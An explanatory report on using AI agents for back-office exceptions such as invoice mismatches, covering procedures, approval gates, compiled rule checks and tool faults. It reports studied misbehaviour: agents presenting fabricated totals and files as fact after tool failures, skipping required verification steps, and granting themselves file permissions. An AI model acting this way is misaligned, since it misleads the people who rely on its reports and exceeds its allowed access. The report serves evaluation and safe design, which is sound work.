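# AI agents in back-office work: handling exceptions, placing human approvals and deciding when they may run unattended

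## What back-office agents do and what counts as an exception

Back-office work is administration that customers don't see, such as paying suppliers, ordering goods, keeping personnel files and correcting customer records. Much of it consists of reading a document, comparing it with the company's records, and entering or changing something in a software system. Companies have begun to give this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that works in a loop, choosing each action itself and using software tools to carry it out, until the task is done. Older software works well when a case goes as planned, so companies use agents mainly for cases that don't, such as an invoice that does not match its order. Mistakes in these cases are both more likely and harder to spot.

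### One invoice, from e-mail to closed books

Suppose a company has ordered 50 monitors at $180 each, and the supplier's $9,000 invoice arrives as a PDF attached to an email. In the first step, called capture, a clerk or program confirms that the attachment is an invoice and copies out the supplier, invoice number, date, amounts and order number.

The next step is to match the invoice against the company's records. The purchase order records what the company agreed to buy and at what price, and the goods receipt records what the warehouse took in. A two-way match compares the invoice with the purchase order alone. A three-way match also checks the goods receipt, which protects the company from paying for monitors that never arrived. Companies usually allow a tolerance so that a few cents of rounding do not hold up a payment.

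Coding assigns the cost to a ledger account, a department and a tax code. Then the person responsible for the order approves the invoice, or their superior does if the amount is above a set limit. Posting the invoice to the accounting system records the debt, and the next payment run sends the money. Some invoices, such as electricity bills, have no purchase order to match against, so the company has to rely on coding and approval to catch mistakes.

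The last step is reconciliation, in which someone compares the invoices on the books with the payments that left the bank. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), a paper about a system of several cooperating agents, lists the usual complications: supplier names spelled in different ways, payments split across periods, and invoice dates that do not match payment dates. A missing invoice number breaks both the audit trail and the check for duplicates.

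### The agent's loop

An agent works through the monitor invoice in a short loop. The language model reads its instructions, the e-mail and the results of earlier steps, then decides on one next step. It issues a tool call, which is a request to another program with the details filled in, such as a request to fetch a purchase order, look up a supplier or post an amount to an account. The other program carries out the request and returns a result. The model reads this result together with everything that came before, and the loop begins again. The language model is the planner, which means it decides each step but never accesses the ledger directly.

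The agent fetches the order and the goods receipt. If both match the invoice at 50 monitors, it proposes a code and sends the invoice for approval. If the goods receipt shows 48, the agent can work out what to do without anyone having written down the steps in advance. It can search for a second delivery and carry on if it finds that the warehouse booked two more monitors that morning under a separate receipt. If it finds nothing, it drafts a message to the supplier about a $360 overcharge.

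In 2022, Yao and colleagues published a method called ReAct. *ProAgent* (2023), an early attempt to bring language models into office automation, cites it as a dynamic way for agents to work through a task.

### Workflow, robot or agent

Before agents, one of the two main ways for a company to automate its invoices was a fixed workflow, in which a developer lays out every step and branch beforehand. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes platforms where trained staff build these workflows by connecting prefabricated blocks on a screen, and an event or a schedule then starts the finished workflow. One of the blocks may well contain a language model, for instance to read the PDF, but the workflow is still not an agent. According to *Agentic Systems* (2025), the difference is that an agent can change the sequence of steps as it goes,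 while a workflow follows a sequence set in advance.

The other choice was robotic process automation (RPA), in which a program follows a script to click and type on the same screens a clerk uses. RPA is useful when software has no other way to access an old system.

Both follow a path set in advance, so both stop when a case leaves it. A developer can add a branch for short deliveries, another for price differences and a third for invoices that cover two orders, but there will always be more exceptions to add. For *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues (2024) interviewed the head of revenue operations at a large business-to-business company that had tried a robot on a single invoice process. The company paid $150,000 to the robot's vendor and $100,000 to outside consultants, and going live took more than a year. The robot was right 60% of the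 time at first. Six more months of work raised that to 95%, with two full-time staff monitoring it. Five people working with the robot now did what had taken 20, but the company still declined to extend it to other processes. At a hospital in the same study, quarterly updates to the patient-record software kept breaking the robot.

When a software robot meets a case it has no rule for, it should set the case aside. In an example from the documentation of UiPath, a large vendor of robotic process automation (RPA), the robot logs the business exception and marks the transaction as failed. A clerk then takes over, so the department has automated its easy invoices but still handles the difficult ones by hand.

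An agent is probably the wrong purchase for easy invoices. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, had a scripted robot and an agent fetch the right medical reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's web portal, twice, a week apart. The robot chose correctly for 98.9% of the documents and the agent for 96.5%. The robot took 16 seconds per patient and the agent 207, and each report cost 3 cents with the robot and nearly 19 with the agent. The agent was also less consistent, missing five reports in the first round and none in the second for the same patients. However, the agent ran on a small, cheap model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite), and the portal's layout never changed, so the experiment did not test the adaptability for which people buy agents. Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, found much the same for data entry,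 monitoring and document extraction. The robot was faster and more reliable where nothing varied, while the agent was more flexible and much quicker to set up.

The case for an agent therefore rests on the exceptions, and vendors' product lists reflect that. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists one agent for two-way and three-way matching, which takes tolerances, limits and earlier invoices into account, another for invoice exceptions in general, and one for missing goods receipts. Alyona Mysko, who runs the finance-software company Fuelfinance, says in The Daily Upside's *Can AI Keep Its Time-Saving Promise to CFOs?*, "There's no return if you switch from doing every line to checking every line." In her example, someone who used to check 3,000 rows should now check 10. That works only if the agent gets the other 2,990 right and picks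 out the correct 10.

A company can combine fixed workflows and agents in the same process. Many workflow platforms now offer agents as a workflow step, so a fixed workflow can process ordinary invoices and call an agent when the match fails. Even the agent that Schulz and colleagues built left filtering, downloading and duplicate checks to ordinary code.

### Business exceptions, technical exceptions and the limits of authority

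A business exception is a case that the normal procedure does not cover. For example, a supplier bills for 50 monitors when the warehouse received 48, or an invoice arrives for a repair that someone arranged by telephone without a purchase order. The data are sound and every program is working, but the case still needs a decision, either under the company's rules or from one of its people.

A technical exception is a fault in the tools or the data. For example, a request to the accounting system may time out, or a search for a supplier's earlier invoices may return only the first 100 of 240 when the duplicate the agent is looking for is number 173. The remedy is to repeat the request or repair the tool, after which the business question may be simple.

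In practice the two can look alike. "No goods receipt found" may mean that the monitors are still on a lorry, that the search used the wrong order number, or that the warehouse system was down and returned an empty list instead of an error. In the first case the agent should hold the invoice and ask. In the other two it should search again, because writing to the supplier about undelivered goods would embarrass the company.

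Some cases fit neither description. Everything matches, the tools work, and the right course is clear, but the agent has no authority to take it. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent handling a $45,000 consulting invoice. The agent finds that the vendor is approved and low-risk and that the purchase order is for exactly $45,000, so it concludes that the invoice matches. But company policy requires the procurement department to review any invoice over $25,000. The agent is using an outdated procedure with a higher threshold, and it overlooks a field in the vendor record that calls for procurement review. The order record also shows procurement's approval as still pending. Although the amounts matched, the invoice needed someone else's consent, so the agent should have escalated it, that is, handed it to a person.

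Amount is the obvious limit, but not the only one. An ITWeb article that promotes a software reseller, and so has an interest in the subject, suggests leaving first-time suppliers, tax treatment, large write-offs and dealings with related parties to people, however capable the agent is. The list is reasonable, because a company may want a named person to answer for these decisions even when they are easy.

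An agent cannot learn from a general definition where a particular company draws these lines. In one task from the test set *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a language model has to build an agent that checks supplier invoices against what was agreed and flags those a person should stop. The model does not receive the rule for flagging, and the sample data contain no examples of several kinds of fault. It has to ask the customer for the rule, much as anyone setting up a real agent does.

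### How far companies have gone

The broadest recent figures come from a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. The shares are much lower within any one department. According to IDM's summary of the survey, *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, IT leads with 12%, followed by knowledge management with 11% and software engineering with 10%, and manufacturing is last with 3%. Corporate finance and human resources must therefore be between 3% and 10%.

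Usage data support this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by agents running on the company's models. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, and finance for no more than a few percent. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The data come from one provider and end in early 2026, and they somewhat overstate programming's share of agent work because a coding task involves many calls.

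Surveys of finance departments give higher figures but should be read with more caution. In *Finance Chiefs Struggling to Deliver in Face of Growing Pressure* (2026), from Basware, which sells invoice software, 72% of 200 finance leaders named accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, as the most obvious place to start with agents. More tellingly, Basware also found that 61% said their organisation had rolled out custom-built agents largely as an experiment. Basware's *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (2026) presents a later study, which the company commissioned from Forrester, that found 67% of finance teams using AI in accounts payable, but this figure covers AI of any kind, not only agents. PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) reports in October that finance departments have been quick to adopt generative AI but far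 more cautious about letting it act on its own. Microsoft's Payables Agent, for example, prepares invoices and leaves the approval to a person.

### An invented department in numbers

Suppose the fictional company that bought the monitors receives 10,000 invoices a month, of which 8,500 are ordinary and 1,500 are exceptions. Its agent makes about 200 errors a month. Each error leads to a wrong posting that costs $400 on average, including overpayments, late fees and the time spent fixing it.

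| | Ordinary invoices | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices per month | 8,500 | 1,500 |
| Share the agent gets wrong | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Errors per month (average) | 42.5 | 157.5 |
| Average loss per invoice, without review | $2 | $42 |
| Loss per month, without review | $17,000 | $63,000 |

The overall error rate is 2%, but the errors are concentrated in exceptions, which make up 15% of the invoices and nearly 80% of the errors. The company can add an approval gate, where software holds the agent's postings until an authorised person approves them. Each review takes two minutes and costs $2, and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. Reviewing every invoice would take about 333 hours a month, roughly the hours of two full-time employees.

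All these figures are made up, and a real department should replace them with its own. The error rates are lower than the 3.5% of wrong choices that Schulz and colleagues measured for their small-model agent, though on a different task. The $400 may also be low, since a single wrongly processed invoice cost tens of thousands of dollars at the company that Wornow and colleagues studied.

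## Writing down the procedure and dividing it between code and model

Most departments already have written procedures, often called standard operating procedures (SOPs), but these are meant for people who know the job. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) quotes the patient registration procedure of a Texas health centre, in which two steps tell staff to verify a patient's insurance. Neither step explains how to do this or why the check happens twice. Experienced staff fill such gaps from memory, but an agent has to guess, and it may guess differently from one patient to the next.

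### What to write down

Each step in an agent's procedure needs to specify the tool to call, the values to send and the result required to continue. Limits have to be numbers, so "large invoices need a second approval" becomes "invoices over $25,000 need a second approval".

In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) measured the effect of this kind of rewriting on SOP-Bench, a set of business tasks for testing agents. They reworded its procedures with the keywords of internet standards, where MUST marks a requirement and MAY an option. The keywords alone made almost no difference. When the new text also named the exact tool and inputs for each step, gave the decision thresholds and spelled out the edge cases, the share of tasks that the model DeepSeek V3.2 got right rose from 61% to 83%. However, some of that gain came from runs that skipped more than half of the prescribed tool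 calls. Such runs produced about 5% of the right answers, up from 0.3% with the old wording.

Coded values need the same care, because business software accepts only fixed codes in many fields. In SAP's purchasing software, for example, a standard purchase order has the type NB. Khan and Farea (2026), in *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes*, gave an agent 56 requests that implied such a code without naming it. In the 127 runs where the agent tried to create a record, it made up 60 codes, such as EX WORKS for the delivery term EXW. Pasting the lists of valid codes into its instructions eliminated the made-up codes, but 46% of those runs still contained an invalid call, mostly because the agent used nonexistent field names. With a full specification of fields, codes and links between records, only 3 of 101 runs contained an invalid call. However, with this specification, the agent did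 nothing in more than a quarter of its runs.

The procedure should also state which steps must happen in a fixed sequence and leave the rest free. Payment has to follow approval, but it hardly matters whether the agent looks up the supplier or the purchase order first. The technical descriptions that come with business software list records and fields, but not the sequence in which a company uses them. Khan and Farea added this sequence with a process graph, which links each activity to the records it uses and to the next activity. An agent that searches for purchase orders then also learns that a goods receipt comes next, and which fields and codes the receipt requires.

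On 81 requests with several steps, each run three times, the agent with the map completed 38.7%, compared with 10.3% for an agent with ordinary text search. Much of the difference arose because the agent with text search neither read nor wrote a record in 173 of its 243 runs. The result is encouraging but tentative. On an earlier set of 26 requests, text search did better, though not by a statistically significant margin. The software was also a simulation that checked the agent's calls against the same descriptions used to build the map.

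Each rule needs a named owner who can settle what it means and who updates it when the policy changes. Listing the owner and a review date beside each rule also makes it easier to catch an outdated procedure like the one that misled the agent in TRACE.

### The exception catalogue

The steps cover the ordinary case, and a catalogue lists the exceptions. The best source for the catalogue is the department's own past cases. In the invented department, a clerk who spent one minute on each of a month's 1,500 exceptions could sort them all by cause in 25 hours.

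A ready-made classification helps with the sorting. Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede (2006), in *Workflow Exception Patterns*, reviewed the research and the commercial workflow systems of the time and found five kinds of exception that software can detect. They apply to a work item, which is one step in one case:

- A failed work item cannot go any further, for example because the accounting program crashes during posting.
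- A missed deadline means that nobody finished the step in time, such as an approval that is still open when an early-payment discount expires.
- An unavailable resource is either missing data or a missing person, such as an archived purchase order or a manager on leave.
- An external event comes from outside the step, as when a supplier withdraws an invoice halfway through approval.
- A violated constraint breaks a rule that must always hold, such as the rule that a company pays only for goods it has received.

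For each exception, the department then has to make three decisions. The first is what happens to the step itself, which might continue, restart, go to someone else or end as failed. The second is what happens to the rest of the case, and sometimes to other cases. For example, if a criminal has taken over a supplier's e-mail account, every open invoice from that supplier should stop. The third is whether and how to repair the damage. The department can do nothing, roll back to an earlier point or compensate for the error, for example by obtaining a credit note.

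Here is a full entry for the monitor invoice, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exception | Supplier bills for more units than the warehouse received |
| Type | Violated constraint |
| How to recognise it | The invoice quantity is higher than the total of all goods receipts for that order line |
| Checks before acting | Confirm that the warehouse system is working and the order number is right; search for a second receipt; look for a credit note |
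| This step | Leave the match open and hold the invoice with code QTY |
| Rest of the case | Coding may continue; approval and payment wait |
| Repair | None before posting; after posting, a credit note for the difference |
| Message | Draft to the supplier with the order number, both quantities and the amount in dispute; a clerk sends it |
| Hand to a person | The difference exceeds $1,000, the supplier disputes the count, or five working days pass without a reply |
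| Rule owner | Head of accounts payable; next review in January |
| Past case | 50 monitors billed, 48 received, $360 overcharge |

The entry separates facts the agent can look up from decisions the company has already made. It also puts the checks first, to rule out a technical exception.

No catalogue will be complete because, as Russell and colleagues point out, a company can write responses only to the kinds of exception it expects. SAP's *Exceptions in the Workflow Definition* describes an older release in which a workflow goes into error status if it has no follow-up step for an application or system error. An agent can do better by investigating an unfamiliar case and summarising what it finds. The catalogue therefore needs a last entry for everything else, which lets the agent read records but not change them before it hands the case to a person. The company can then add that person's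 decision to the catalogue as a new entry.

### How well agents follow a written procedure

Scores on SOP-Bench have risen a good deal since the first version in June 2025, when Nandi and colleagues reported average success of 27% for a plain tool-calling agent and 48% for one built on ReAct. The current version, which Amazon's *SOP Bench* summarises, has more than 2,000 tasks from 12 business fields, with procedures written by human experts. Schabert and Peters cite its results as 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3% for the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In their own tests in July and August 2026, with the reworded procedures, the best of four open-weight models (Kimi K2.5) reached 85.5%, counting only right answers from runs that made at least half of the expected tool calls. The tasks and wording changed between these tests, so the scores do not form a clean trend, but even the best model gave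 a wrong answer or skipped more than half of the expected tool calls on about one task in seven.

It is hard to tell from a success rate which steps an agent gets wrong. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) identified them by turning manuals into checks that a computer can apply to an agent's tool calls. One manual, for hardware purchases, requires an inventory check before anyone fetches an item from the warehouse and forbids a purchase order for an item in stock. For each test case, a language model wrote a list of required and forbidden calls. Separately, it wrote a formal description of the same rules, stating what must be true before each tool may run. A logic solver, a program that searches for contradictions, then looked for sequences of calls that satisfied one version and broke the other. Any such sequence meant that at least one version contained a mistake, which the language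 model tried to repair.

Of 703 test cases generated in this way, 285 passed the automatic comparison and a final human review. The conflicts that remained after attempted repairs came mainly from ambiguities in the manuals, so a department can also use the method to find rules that need an owner's decision. Some of the checks were themselves faulty because they required one exact spelling of a delivery address and would have failed an agent for writing "United Kingdom" instead of "UK".

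Six small and mid-sized models then attempted the 285 tasks, five times each. Of the 10,895 checks they failed, 76% involved a required call that the agent never made, and 20% involved a forbidden call. Only 2% came from making the right calls in the wrong order. The skipped calls were mostly lookups. In one task, a customer asked to swap an item on an order. In all five attempts, Qwen3.6 looked up the customer, the order and both items, found that the order could no longer be changed, and did not change it. Two smaller models looked up the order and immediately changed it in all five attempts.

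### Which steps code should fix

If the whole procedure is in the prompt, the model has to work out which step comes next. The company can instead have ordinary code control the order of the steps and use the model only for the work inside each one. Schabert and Peters compared the two approaches in 15,475 trials across 13 business fields, with four models and identical procedure texts. In one condition, the agent received the full text at the start. In the other, a server released one step, waited for the agent to report a result, and then released the next.

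The agents followed the procedure more closely when they received it one step at a time. The share of trials in which they made at least half of the expected tool calls rose from 76–95%, depending on the model, to 95–99%. In the task of verifying business customers, when the prompt contained the full procedure, 31–49% of each model's right answers came from runs that had skipped more than half of the checks. This fell to 0–8% when the agents received one step at a time. An auditor would care about the difference even though the answers were right, because the agents had skipped most of the verification in those runs.

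These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, since requiring only half of the expected calls is lenient. When the researchers required all of them, two of the larger models did slightly worse with separate steps. The effect on accuracy also depended on the model. For the smallest, Ministral 3 8B, the share of right answers with a followed procedure rose from 61% to 67.5%, while the three larger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 percentage points of overall accuracy. Separate steps cost two to three times as much to run, but that matters little here, because the small model still cost only 1.5 cents per right answer and an average exception loses the invented department $42.

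A software engineer at the company Imprint arrived at a similar division by trial and error. *Building an internal agent* describes a small agent that searched a chat channel for proposed code changes and marked those already merged. It sometimes marked changes that were still waiting for review, and nobody then looked at them. The engineer put an ordinary script in control instead of the model, though the script can still call a model where judgement is needed. The company still starts every workflow with the model in control and moves the unreliable ones into code. This is a sensible way to learn where the model fails, but a finance department should do it on test records, since a wrong payment does more harm than a wrong mark in a chat.

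For each step, it helps to ask whether a programmer could write a rule that gives the right answer for every input. For the monitor invoice, a programmer could do this for the duplicate check, the subtraction of 48 from 50, the approval limit and the posting, so these steps belong in code. Reading an unusual PDF, tracing a second delivery and interpreting the supplier's reply belong to the model.

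### Prompt, judge or compiled rules

Even with a sensible division, something has to stop the agent from breaking the procedure in the parts left to the model. The simplest method is to state the rules in the prompt and rely on the agent to follow them. A second is to have another model judge each tool call before it runs. The third is to compile the rules into a small program that sits between the agent and its tools, tracks what has happened so far, and refuses any call that breaks a rule.

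*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) illustrates the third method with a company that allows refunds only after approval and only up to $42. As a formula, the rule is (¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42). The first part means "no refund until there is an approval", and the second means "every refund is at most $42". The program starts in a state where it refuses every refund. An approval moves it to a second state, where it checks each refund against the limit. If the agent then proposes a $50 refund, the program refuses the call before any money moves and returns the reason, so that the agent can correct itself.

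They tested their system, ContrAgent, against the other two methods on 280 customer-service tasks from SOPBench, a different test set from Amazon's similarly named SOP-Bench. The written procedure allowed some of the tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
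| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Compiled rules | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The judge blocked nearly everything it should have, but also most of what it should have let through, so a department that relied on it would have to process three-quarters of its legitimate cases by hand. The prompt did better, but its performance fell as procedures grew. With ten or more constraints, the agent completed only 18% of the allowed tasks. The prompt's results also depended on the model. With a cheaper one, its blocking rate fell from 94% to 45%, while the compiled rules stayed at 98%.

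The size of this win may be overstated. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software. The test set supplies each procedure as an explicit graph of constraints, which is much easier to compile than a department's manual. The main comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, and a stronger judge might well block fewer legitimate calls. The advantage in consistency is more certain, because a program returns the same result for the same sequence of calls every time.

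Compiled rules can only check what a program can observe. They can enforce "no payment before approval" but cannot judge whether a supplier's explanation is convincing. A rule that blocks a purchase order until the agent has checked the inventory would stop many of the hasty changes that Anand and colleagues recorded, but it would not stop an agent that checks the inventory and misreads the result. Compiled rules also cannot force an agent to finish its work, although ContrAgent reports obligations that are still open when a run ends. It therefore makes sense to explain the whole procedure in the prompt and compile the rules whose violation would cost money or break the law.

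### The price of fixed steps

Every step fixed in code brings back some of the rigidity that made companies look beyond software robots. In the step-by-step trials, performance fell most in procedures with many branches, where the agent could not see the later steps. Averaged over the four models, the share of cases in which the agent both followed the procedure and gave the right answer fell by 21.6 percentage points in a video classification task and by 14 in one of the tasks on detecting referral fraud. Invoice exceptions branch in much the same way, because what the agent should do next depends on what it has just found.

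An agent that follows fixed steps also repeats any mistakes in them. In a pilot of a customer-service procedure, Schabert and Peters found that the agent checked whether to escalate a case before checking whether to treat it as resolved. Giving the agent the procedure one step at a time scored 14 points below giving it the full prompt. Putting the two conditions in the right order cut the gap to 4 points. The record of each step made the fault easy to find. Without such a record, an agent following a bad procedure can make the same error for months.

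Someone also has to keep the procedure up to date. Khan and Farea timed linking activities to records in their process graph and estimated that 41 activities would take about 14 hours. A language model could draft the links and found 93% of the correct ones, but about a fifth of its suggestions were wrong, so a person still had to check them all. This is manageable for one department but a lot of work for a company with hundreds of processes.

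Rules that only forbid actions leave the agent more flexibility than a fixed sequence of steps. For the monitor invoice, the company can block approval until the agent has searched the goods receipts, and block any payment above the value of the goods received. The agent can still search under another order number, read the warehouse's messages or ask the supplier for a delivery note, even if nobody thought to write those steps down.

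## What agents do when a tool or a record fails

Even the best procedure depends on the records an agent looks up. If the warehouse system returns an incomplete list of goods receipts, the agent can follow every step and still hold an invoice that the company should pay. To avoid this, it has to notice that the list is incomplete, change its plan, for instance by searching under the supplier's name, and reach the right decision about the invoice. If it still can't check the delivery, it has to report that.

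An agent that overlooks the missing receipts needs a check on its data, while one that notices they are missing but gets stuck needs another place to look for them. An ordinary success rate counts both as failures, so it is little help in choosing between these fixes.

### Which faults agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured separately whether agents noticed a fault, replanned and recovered. Six models worked in simulated software on 24 tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. In four-fifths of the 1,920 trials, a layer between the agent and its tools was set to cause one fault. The fault was a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed input field, or a wrong value that looked normal, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60% or a list with one entry missing.

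When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials, and the kind of error made almost no difference. When the tool returned a plausible wrong value, they did so in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where nothing was wrong with the result.

At these rates, the agent's own warnings are a poor guide to which values are wrong. Suppose the invented department's agent makes one lookup for each of its 10,000 monthly invoices, and 2% of the lookups return a plausible wrong value. At Kraishan's rates, the agent would question about 118 of the 200 wrong values and miss 82. It would also question about 2,600 of the 9,800 correct ones, so only about one in 23 of the values it questioned would be wrong. The false-alarm rate may differ in accounting software. The measure also misses faults that an agent noticed but didn't write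 about.

To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the software's final state in each trial with its state after a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout, a renamed field or a wrong value matched a fault-free run about 60% of the time, which is within the normal variation between runs. Only a missing tool clearly reduced agreement, to 39.9%. Anyone who expected each faulty run to match a single clean one would have blamed all four faults for differences that mostly arise without them.

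The result for wrong values is less reassuring than it looks, because the comparison covers only what the agent changed in the software, not what it told the user. If an agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to the finance director, the ledger is still correct, so the comparison misses the error.

### How missing rows become a wrong total

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, focused on what agents report. They gave four agents 30 tasks that involved reading files, querying databases and fetching data from a local web server. Each task had a known right answer and a second way to reach it if the first failed. The researchers then caused nine types of fault at chosen points. This technique, called fault injection, is also useful for testing an agent before it goes live. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up about half the time when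 the agent tried again, while the other six faults persisted.

Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the share of correct answers ranged from 19% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. Between 6% and 26% of each model's runs ended in a confident fabrication, in which the agent presented a wrong or unsupported value as fact. In the remaining runs, which the researchers call honest failures, the agent said the data were unavailable or gave no result.

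A high success rate did not guarantee honest failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 (63%), but it fabricated in 19% of its runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4. Differences between faults were larger still:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, no error message | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
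| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program ended with an error code | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

One agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows and no error. The agent added those rows and reported $32,000 as the total across all rows. The correct total was $48,750, so the answer was 34% too low. The agent's arithmetic was right and every number came from a real record, so a manager who saw only the answer would have no reason to doubt it.

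Kaynar and colleagues call it silent ingestion when an agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them and bases its answer on them. The runs did not support another explanation they had considered, that agents fabricate after repeated failures. Where a persistent fault produced a visible error, agents that retried the same call three or more times fabricated in 7% of runs and failed honestly in 82%, while those that retried at most once fabricated in 20.7%. When the data were partial or garbled, agents hardly ever repeated the call.

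A second experiment kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Partial data, which an agent can mistake for a complete result, led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs. An empty but valid result did so in 19.8%, and a message that the data were unavailable, which is much harder to mistake for data, did so in 16%.

The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of partial data, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for instance when the result had only one row. The researchers' claim that the type of fault matters more than the model needs some caution. The type of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model 3.8%, so most of the variation came from something else.

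The low success rate after a denied permission also depends on the rules of the test, which barred agents from changing file permissions themselves. When the researchers lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This counts as recovery in an experiment, but a finance department is unlikely to want an agent that can give itself access to the payroll file.

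### When the agent can see the error

An agent that is refused access to data does not always report this honestly. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), a coding agent had to fetch data, write a result file and check it with tests. When the data service refused access, the agent still wrote a result file in two of six runs with Qwen3-8B as its model, and in three of six with Qwen3-32B. It had no data, so it must have made up the contents. Six runs per model are too few to give more than a rough rate, but a made-up file that passes for a finished job is among the worst outcomes a department could get.

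Woo and colleagues mainly studied whether it matters where an error message appears in the conversation. An agent should retry after a temporary failure, correct a faulty input, and stop and tell the user after a refusal. When the message was returned as the result of the tool call, as is normal, five of six models retried after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and restated the error in the user's message, the same five models almost always responded correctly.

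However, removing the failed call also reduced how often Llama-3.3-70B stopped after an error it could not fix, from 95% of cases to 2%. When the failed call stayed in the conversation, followed by a new message with one sentence of advice, the model stopped in 100% of cases. With the same setup, the coding agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs and never wrote a false file.

The method depends on the quality of the advice. The researchers' software had to guess the kind of error from its wording, and in one set of tasks it gave the right advice for only 30% of explicit errors. Success on those errors still rose by 10 to 14 percentage points, but the method made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. A company that controls its own tools can do better by having each tool label its errors as temporary, correctable or final. It should allow automatic retries only where repetition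 is safe, because repeating a payment request may pay the supplier twice.

An error message may also point to the wrong place. If the accounting system rejects a posting because the cost centre is closed, the error appears at the posting step, but the agent may have caused it earlier by choosing an old code. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a classification built around this problem. It sorts 36 types of exception, collected from 55 earlier studies, by the part of the system affected, such as the goal, the agent's memory, a tool or an outside system. It also marks whether each type arises while the agent reasons and plans, while it acts, or in either phase.

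For each type, SHIELDA prescribes the same three decisions as an entry in the exception catalogue does. If a simple remedy such as a retry fails, the system looks for a cause in the agent's plan or hands the case to a person.

The classification is a useful checklist, but the only evidence that the system works is one case in which a coding agent tried to change a protected file and the hosting service blocked the change. Retrying could not have helped, because the plan was wrong. Zhou and colleagues simulated part of the system by analysing the logs by hand.

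### Reasoning and instructions to be careful

Agents may detect errors better when they reason more. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, the share of correct answers stayed the same, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. Writing "this list looks short" gives an agent a chance to act on the problem.

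Kraishan's results suggest the opposite. The study compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem in a separate phase before they respond, with models from the same families that lack that phase. The reasoning models treated a fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery did not differ significantly. The gap in noticing faults was clearest in the Qwen pair and less certain in the other two.

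The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without written reasoning, whereas Kraishan compared reasoning models with standard models that could still comment on each result before acting. The reasoning models may also have detected faults during their separate reasoning phase but not reported them afterwards. It therefore makes sense to have the agent write down its assessment of each result, but not to buy a reasoning model to catch bad data.

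Telling agents to be careful has had similarly mixed results. Kaynar and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% when access was denied. With partial data it rose from 38% to 40%, because an agent doesn't report missing rows it hasn't detected. Kraishan told one pair of Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, but this had no measurable effect on how often they detected problems.

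In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had more success with a longer instruction that warned the agent that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover. They tested nine models on 400 tasks, with either explicit errors or silent faults, in which results had the right format but the wrong content. The instruction raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate under temporary silent faults from 7% to 43%, still well below its 71% without faults.

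The difference may arise partly because some faults are easier for an attentive reader to spot. The researchers' example of a silent fault is a negative stock count, which looks wrong as soon as someone thinks to check it. But a supplier's first 100 invoices look normal even when another 140 are missing. A general warning is easy to add and worth including, but it can't replace comparing the number of rows received with the number that exist.

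### A monitor for the final answer

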